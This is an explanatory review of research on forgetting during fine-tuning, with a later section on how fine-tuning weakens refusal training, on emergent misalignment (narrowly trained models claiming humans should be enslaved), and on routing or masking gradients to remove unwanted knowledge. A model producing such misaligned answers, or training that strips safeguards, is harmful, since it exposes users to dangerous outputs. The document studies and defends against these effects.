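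By default, the method protects 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that leaves 41 free directions on each side, so training can adjust only 41² = 1,681 independent numbers out of 16.8 million. This also makes the update low-rank, with a rank of at most 41. A matrix with 12,288 inputs and 4,096 outputs leaves about 338,000 adjustable numbers, because its singular directions can't cover all the inputs. An optional refresh recalculates the protected directions every 10 or 100 steps, so training can change more of the matrix over time.

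Subspace Tuning keeps outputs exactly the same only for inputs that lie entirely along protected directions. Most old inputs probably lie partly along free directions, so their outputs can still change. Gradient projection would protect those directions too, but Subspace Tuning needs only the weights and no record of old inputs.

### Why the projection must come last

Like a mask, the projection has to apply to the optimizer's final step, here mainly because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and can turn a safe gradient into an unsafe step. Suppose the free direction for two weights is (0.96, 0.28) and the projected gradient lies exactly along it. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its absolute value and moves the weights along (1, 1). About 23% of that step's squared length lies along the protected direction.

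Chavan and colleagues measured this by training a model with half a billion weights on eight very short completions, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. They recorded how much the loss rose on four unrelated sentences:

| What they projected | Share of the change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
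| The gradient and the final step | 0% | 3.28 |
| The final step only | 0% | 0.13 |

The third row is hard to explain if forgetting depends only on where the update lies. None of that update lay in protected directions, but it did more harm than the update with 69% of its change in them. Chavan and colleagues explain that Adam sets its step sizes from the gradients it receives, so projecting the gradient first makes the later steps the wrong size. An update that moves too far can evidently do harm even within the free directions.

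### Results on Qwen3

In the main scaling experiment, Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on science problems for five passes through the data. They measured older abilities with five benchmarks of science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. These are the results without refresh:

| Model size (weights) | Science before training | Science, ordinary fine-tuning | Science, Subspace Tuning | Change in older abilities, ordinary | Change in older abilities, Subspace Tuning |
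|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 54.1 | 69.5 | 67.1 | −30.4 | −8.0 |
| 4 billion | 67.9 | 73.4 | 80.4 | −36.5 | −3.6 |
| 8 billion | 60.2 | 76.1 | 85.4 | −33.9 | −0.9 |
| 14 billion | 69.4 | 78.0 | 86.5 | −37.7 | −0.9 |

The restricted models with 8 billion or more weights stayed within about a point of their original scores and also learned more science. When the 8B model trained on financial questions, its older abilities improved steadily as the share of protected directions rose from 10% to 99%.

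The projection also helped an on-policy method. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides another copy as it writes its own attempt. On science with the 8B model, self-distillation lowered older ability by 24.0 points on its own and by 1.5 points with Subspace Tuning. On-policy training therefore does not always prevent forgetting.

The results are weaker on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training on tool use, scores on earlier abilities fell by 11.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 5.6 with Subspace Tuning. But on one common-sense benchmark, the score fell from 80.5 to 74.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 65.5 with Subspace Tuning. On science, the model couldn't learn the task with 99% of the directions protected, and with 90% protected it forgot as much as with ordinary fine-tuning.

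The most serious weakness is the choice of learning rate. In the Qwen3 experiments, Chavan and colleagues used 0.00005 for both ordinary fine-tuning and Subspace Tuning, and they acknowledge that the best rate may differ between the two. When they varied the rate on the financial questions, ordinary fine-tuning learned best at the lowest one they tried, 0.00001. The large losses in the table may therefore come partly from a learning rate that was too high. Subspace Tuning was much less sensitive to the rate, which is a practical advantage.

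It's also unclear how much the choice of directions matters. Random masks over individual weights gave much of the protection that scored masks did, so a useful control would allow updates in the same number of randomly chosen directions.

### Testing one view against the other

Subspace Tuning also reduced output drift, with a KL divergence from the original model two to four times smaller than the same training method produced without the restriction. This seems to support the output view, because the restriction might work simply by keeping the outputs close to the original ones.

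To test that idea, Chavan and colleagues dropped the restriction and penalized drift in the outputs directly, adding λ KL(π‖π₀) to the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on financial questions lowered the 8B model's average score on older abilities from 78.0 to 23.6. With λ set to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the average fell to 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy on the new task from 73.4% to 66.0%, and no setting came close to Subspace Tuning.

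This result is weaker evidence that forgetting depends on which weights change than it appears, because the two measurements used different text. The penalty applied to the answers in the new training data, while the two- to fourfold reduction was in drift on Wikipedia articles. Drift on general text is close to a measure of forgetting itself, so a method that forgets less should score well on it whatever the reason. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise measures drift on tasks that the model should retain.

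Shenfeld and colleagues' prediction concerns drift on the new task's prompts, so the decisive test would be to measure Subspace Tuning's drift on those prompts. If the drift is as large as in ordinary fine-tuning, the model has moved far on the new task without forgetting, and the output view is wrong for this kind of update. If the drift is much smaller, the restriction may work by finding solutions closer to the original model, as reinforcement learning does.

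The penalty's failure doesn't refute the output view either. Supervised fine-tuning requires the model to reproduce particular answers. If those are unlike anything it would have written, it can't reproduce them and stay close to its original outputs. Reinforcement learning and the specially chosen labels in the digit experiment avoid this conflict by using correct answers that are already close to those outputs. The penalty also used KL(π‖π₀), the reverse of the direction that predicted forgetting best.

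### Apparent forgetting as a habit of answering

Some models score lower on old tasks because they pick up a habit from the new one. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, five skills in a row: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time. Scores on eight general benchmarks dropped sharply after the counting stage. They partly recovered when the model was trained on a different specialized task, and since it had not practiced the abilities that returned, those abilities cannot have been erased.

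The researchers suspected that the model had developed a bias towards numbers. They asked it to caption ordinary pictures and, at each position in the caption, recorded the highest probability it gave to any number word or digit. The average of these probabilities rose as training on counting continued and had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". The model still recognized objects but described them as if asked to count.

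The size of this bias depended on which parts of the network they trained. A feed-forward block in these models has two matrices, called gate and up, that detect features in the input, and a down-projection that writes the result back into the main stream of activations. These are the average changes in points over three orderings of the five skills:

| Part trained | Improvement on each new skill | Change on general benchmarks |
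|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward blocks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention matrices, without the output matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |

Freezing the down-projection reduced learning by only 0.6 points and forgetting by 13.6. Attention training forgot even less, but it also learned less.

In Qwen2.5-VL, training the gate and up matrices improved new skills by 16.8 points, as much as training the whole language model did. General benchmark scores fell by 4.6 points with gate and up training, compared with 24.6 points when the whole language model was trained. The protection was weaker in LLaVA-NeXT, where the scores fell by 8.7 points with gate and up training.

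These results support both views. The choice of which weights to train made a large difference to forgetting even when learning was nearly equal, apparently because some matrices affect the model's general choice of words more directly than others. The researchers also trained the full feed-forward blocks with a penalty on KL divergence from the previous version of the model, measured on the new task's examples. This prevented most of the number bias and the forgetting, though it could reduce learning. A penalty on new-task text can therefore work in some settings, although it did not in the experiments with Qwen3. The penalty here used the direction KL(π₀‖π), with the previous version as π₀, but the direction may not explain why it worked, because the models and tasks were also very different from those in the Qwen3 experiments.

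### Learning less and forgetting less

A method that learns less usually forgets less. In the three-weight network, where A's target is 0, halving the learning rate for one step on B reduces the harm to A to a quarter of what it was but keeps 58% of the improvement on B. Any method that weakens training will therefore seem to protect A unless methods are compared at the same level of learning on B.

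*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) contains a good example. It taught Qwen2.5-7B the contents of 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the model knew:

| Training | Questions about the news | Mathematics | Instruction-following | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 49.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate chosen for best learning | 40.9 | 24.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
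| The same with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 27.6 | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| LoRA, same learning rate | 35.6 | 43.5 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 45.2 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate learned slightly more than LoRA and kept slightly more of every older ability, although LoRA seems to protect mathematics very well compared with the second row. LoRA was probably undertrained, since it usually needs a much higher learning rate.

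Gaining the last few points on a new task can cause especially heavy forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. One combination scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use than another but kept 9.27 more points of older ability. A researcher who chose settings by tool-use score alone would have picked the combination that forgot more and concluded that supervised fine-tuning causes severe forgetting.

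Joshi and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most severe forgetting, with Llama 3.1 8B learning general knowledge. With different settings, the model learned as much from supervised fine-tuning as from reinforcement learning and forgot essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one of their comparisons, but the model then learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size. Smaller batches give more steps per pass, which helps a model learn at a low learning rate.

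This weakens the claim that on-policy training is necessary to avoid forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the view that forgetting depends on how the outputs change, because supervised training at a low learning rate may also keep the outputs close to the original. Joshi and colleagues could not distinguish the disastrous runs from the harmless ones by the size of the weight change, which they measured in several ways. This agrees with the digit experiment, where weight changes also fit forgetting poorly.

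On-policy training still has some advantage after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation and allowed each to lose at most 3 points on older abilities. The two methods were about equal on science and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3.

A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting even when the model learns just as much. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained small models on English, then on Spanish until they all reached the same loss, and those trained on Spanish with lower learning rates forgot less English. The three-weight network can't reproduce this because every step on B points along the same line, so once B's output reaches 0.5, A's output is 0.25 whatever the learning rate. In a real network, the learning rate must also affect which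 solution the model reaches.

The choice of optimizer can also affect forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that training with SGD caused significantly more forgetting than training with the optimizer used in pretraining when both models had learned the new task equally well. They attribute this to how well the update fits the curvature around the pretrained weights, which depends on the direction the weights move as well as how far.

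Some of the evidence that forgetting depends on which weights change also comes from comparing models that learned the new task equally or nearly equally well. This includes the results for sparse memory finetuning and for shrinking LoRA's intruder dimensions. Neither study tested whether the restricted or edited model's outputs had also drifted less on the new task, so these results show that the choice of weights matters but don't rule out an effect of output drift.

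## Do restricted updates keep safety training intact and unwanted knowledge removable?

Restricting an update does not reliably protect safety training. A small adapter can weaken a model's refusals about as much as full fine-tuning does, and in one set of experiments the smallest adapters changed the model's behaviour most broadly. Restricting updates works better for removing unwanted knowledge, provided that developers confine that knowledge to known weights from the start of training and delete those weights afterwards. So far, the evidence for this comes from small models.

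### Fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can disturb this behaviour like any other ability. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, commonly used datasets could weaken refusals, though less than harmful data did. Safety measures at the time controlled how a finished model answered but did not cover further training by customers.

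Newer studies report that training adapters can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats loss of safety as an established risk of LoRA training.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the model. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained rank-8 adapters on two Llama chat models, then tested the models with requests from 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers also counted answers without a refusal phrase. After training on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87% for Llama 2 7B. The average harmfulness rating rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of those answers must have been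 fairly harmless. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose by only about three percentage points at a sensible learning rate.

When the training data was harmful, training only an adapter made the model almost as harmful as full fine-tuning did. Llama 2's harmfulness score reached 4.66 with LoRA and 4.71 with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only about 4 million weights for a model of nearly 7 billion.

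*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that after fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, a linear classifier can still detect harmfulness in the model's activations. The fine-tuning may therefore damage the link between recognizing harm and refusing, rather than the recognition itself. Similarly, the image models that learned to count still recognized objects but described them differently.

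### How Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

Safe LoRA tries to repair an adapter after training. It needs the weights of both the chat model and the base model from which the developer made it:

1. For each matrix with an adapter, it computes V = W_chat − W_base, the change that chat and safety training made.
2. It computes C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. It compares the adapter's update ΔW with CΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the update alone.

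The reasoning is that V points in directions related to safety, so an update in other directions is more likely to do harm. The method needs no data or further training, and computing C took less than a hundredth of a second on an H100 GPU.

Hsu and colleagues tested it by teaching Llama 2 7B to summarize conversations, with some harmful examples mixed into the data. At a threshold of 0.35, the method changed 7 of the 64 adapted matrices:

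| Training | Summary score | Harmfulness | Answers without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Summaries only, LoRA | 49.6 | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| Summaries and harmful examples, LoRA | 50.7 | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| The same data, Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 1.30 | 8.8% |
| The same data plus a few safe examples, LoRA | 50.2 | 1.32 | 10.3% |

Safe LoRA removed most of the damage and lowered summary quality by less than a point, but adding a few safe examples to the data worked almost as well. The safe examples helped much less when the data was the large set of ordinary instructions: 80% of answers still lacked a refusal with the safe examples, compared with 7% with Safe LoRA.

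Safe LoRA was less effective on Llama 3 8B, where it had to change about 35% of the matrices. When the training data contained only harmless summaries, Safe LoRA lowered the model's summary score from 49.0 to 47.6 and barely changed its safety. The threshold also needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) searched values from 0.1 to 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to several Llama and Qwen models.

Judging by its formula, Safe LoRA may work mainly by shrinking the update. C multiplies the part of the update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value, so it is not a true projection. For an n × n matrix, the average of these factors is ‖V‖/n, which is also the root-mean-square size of V's entries. If chat training changed a typical weight by 0.001, the average factor is 0.001, and almost nothing of the update remains unless it lies along V's few strongest directions.

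Replacing the update in seven matrices may therefore have almost the same effect as deleting the adapter there. Hsu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained only on harmful data and corrected every matrix, the model scored almost the same as before training. Its harmfulness was 1.055, compared with 1.058 before, and its general quality was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31. Deleting the whole adapter would give the original scores exactly. Deleting the adapter from the same seven matrices would be a good control for the summary experiment.

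They also tried the standard projection formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long. They report that it reduced harmfulness to 1.18, but the formula alone can't explain that result. The adapted matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and for any invertible square V the formula gives the identity matrix, which would leave the update unchanged. Numerical error in the inverse might explain the reduction.

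### Does safety have directions of its own?

Methods like Safe LoRA assume that safety depends on directions in weight space that other skills don't use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. They took the strongest singular directions of the weight change from chat training, then either kept only the part of a later update along those directions or removed that part.

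One experiment used training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. These are the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights when they kept half of the possible directions:

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Strongest directions of chat training | 65% | 1.69 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 64% | 1.57 |
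| All | 73% | 1.99 |

The directions from chat training preserved slightly more of the useful learning than random directions did, but also more of the harm. Removing them reduced both. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that weight changes in these directions have large effects whatever the model is learning. This contradicts the reasoning behind Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update along V because that part should be safer. It also makes shrinkage a more likely explanation for Safe LoRA's success.

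In a second test, the researchers compared the strongest directions of different updates. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with fine-tuning on mathematics. If safety had its own directions, harmful fine-tuning should have overlapped most with chat training, because the two push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Chat training teaches much more than safety, so the researchers also trained versions of the models only on safe answers. They still found no separate safety directions.

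Their evidence about activations is weaker. They found that harmful and harmless prompts activate largely the same set of directions, but a linear classifier can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart even if they share all their main directions, just as a line can separate two groups of points that both spread across a plane.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. When its researchers used LoRA to make a model safer, the update was nearly perpendicular to the strongest directions of the model's existing weights, with a similarity usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This helps explain how safety training with LoRA can preserve general skills. It doesn't show that later training on another task will avoid the directions that safety training used, which a developer would need to keep the safety training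 intact.

Newer papers make more modest claims. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks parts of an adapter according to how much they overlap with the directions in which chat training changed the weights. It reports that the model becomes much less harmful and keeps most of the useful learning. It describes those directions as a stand-in for safety that may be noisy and is entangled with other learning, and it does not guarantee safe behaviour.

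### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that refusal tests miss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually test for it by asking the model eight open questions unrelated to the training data and having another language model judge the answers. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code.

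In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give misaligned answers by training a single tiny (rank-1) adapter on narrow bad advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and also saw a sharp rise in misaligned answers. Results on a standard benchmark of harmful requests did not change strongly, so a developer who tested only refusals could have missed the problem.

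Rao and colleagues also found that the effect depended on superficial features of the data. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and protect it from the effects of further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

Smaller adapters are not necessarily safer. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of several ranks. Higher-rank models often answered the test questions with code, so the last column counts only coherent answers in prose:

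| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

With full fine-tuning, the rate was only about 0.3% of all answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens the model's existing general "misaligned persona". A larger update can learn the narrow skill without strengthening that persona.

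This pattern may not be general. The table comes from one run per rank, and the rank-32 effect disappeared in one of five repetitions. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights had low misalignment rates at every rank. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. The risk depends on the data and the model as well as on the size of the update.

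Blocking one harmful direction is also unreliable. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona's direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Keeping fine-tuning perpendicular to this direction reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code. But when they steered a model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-weight model. Training may have compensated by pushing the weights further toward the persona.

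Inoculation prompting worked better for insecure code. Its training prompts openly ask for the unwanted behaviour, so training is less likely to make the model behave that way everywhere. This cut the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero without restricting any weight updates.

### Why a small weight change can have a large effect

Training only a few parameters can still greatly change the weights. The rank-1 adapter in Rao and colleagues' experiment had a scaling factor of 256, which multiplied its contribution to the layer's output.

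The effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. By the earlier formula, ½Fδ², a change of length 0.01 moves the outputs by a KL divergence of 0.5 in a direction where the sensitivity F is 10,000, but by only 0.00005 where F is 1. A rank-1 adapter has a single output direction, but it can change answers on every subject if later layers use that direction to set the tone of an answer or the character the model plays.

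A small shift can also reverse a decision. If a model is choosing between refusing and complying, and refusal scores 4 points higher, a softmax gives refusal a probability of 98%. An update that lowers this advantage by 6 points reduces the probability to 12%. The first few words largely determine the rest of an answer, and research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that safety training acts mainly on those words. An update could therefore disable many refusals by changing only how answers begin.

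### Choosing in advance where a model learns

Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult because developers first have to find it, and it may share weights with useful knowledge. Gradient routing avoids the search by deciding before training which part of the network will learn a subject. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace a layer's activations h with

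m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h)

where m is a mask chosen for each piece of data, and stop passes its input forward unchanged but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. The sum always equals h, so the model's output is the same as without the mask. Only the gradient changes. For unwanted text, m is 1 at the designated neurons and 0 at the others in the layer, which stops the gradient from passing through the others. After training, the developer deletes the designated neurons and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

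In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-weight model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than data filtering, which leaves out the labelled stories and trains on the rest. Gradient routing kept this advantage after the researchers retrained the models on 64 of the unwanted stories. When all the unwanted stories were labelled, retraining restored the least knowledge in the filtered model. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

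The method tolerates missing labels because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled text first teaches the designated neurons useful features. These neurons are also active on similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error there and leaves the other neurons less to learn. A competing method that used separate experts for the two kinds of text lacked this benefit, because it sent unlabelled forest stories only to the ordinary expert.

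A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 words and word pieces related to virology. Deleting the designated neurons at first increased the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on hazardous biology text, so the damage was not selective. After repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on hazardous biology text. An increase of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20%, which is a modest loss of knowledge.

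### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Most of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Their version, selective gradient masking, designates one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in every block, and it masks the gradients of weights instead of activations:

| Training text | Weights used in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
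|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Designated weights |
| Labelled as wanted | All except designated weights | All except designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule keeps text labelled as unwanted from updating the rest of the network. The second trains the model to work without the designated weights, so that deleting them does less damage. Leftover momentum can still move the ordinary weights during a step on unwanted text, but this is less of a problem than with other masks because the running averages for those weights contain no gradients from text labelled as unwanted.

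To test the effect of missing labels, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the weights meant to store Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only about 0.7% of the unlabelled information had leaked into the remaining weights. Filtering out the labelled Spanish would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training data. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but this range is far too small to predict the result for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

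The more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter left out articles classified as biology, and a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much compute an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss, as a share of a full run:

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
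|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. The loss in general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute. The disadvantage against filtering is greater, because the filtered runs used the compute they saved to train on other subjects. The weak filter removed most of the biology knowledge and preserved far more related science, so masking is attractive mainly when missing labels pose a serious risk.

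The deleted knowledge was also slow to return. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until the model knew as much biology as an unfiltered one:

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

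RMU fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representation of a subject. In this test, it changed only the feed-forward weights of three layers. Its effect was quickly reversed, which suggests that it mostly hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Relearning after masking took about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data contained. Some of this resistance to relearning came from the masked model's slightly poorer general ability. The masked model relearned biology faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, and then at about the same rate.

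In principle, one training run could produce both a full model for trusted users and a version without the unwanted knowledge. But with strict masking, even the full model learned only as much biology as an ordinary run would with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this to 70%, and after deletion the model still had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary run with 12% of the compute.

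The method has to be in place before pretraining, so it can't remove knowledge from existing models. Shilov and colleagues measured loss on text, not the ability to carry out dangerous tasks. They expect that a user could still give the model the missing information in a prompt, as with data filtering.
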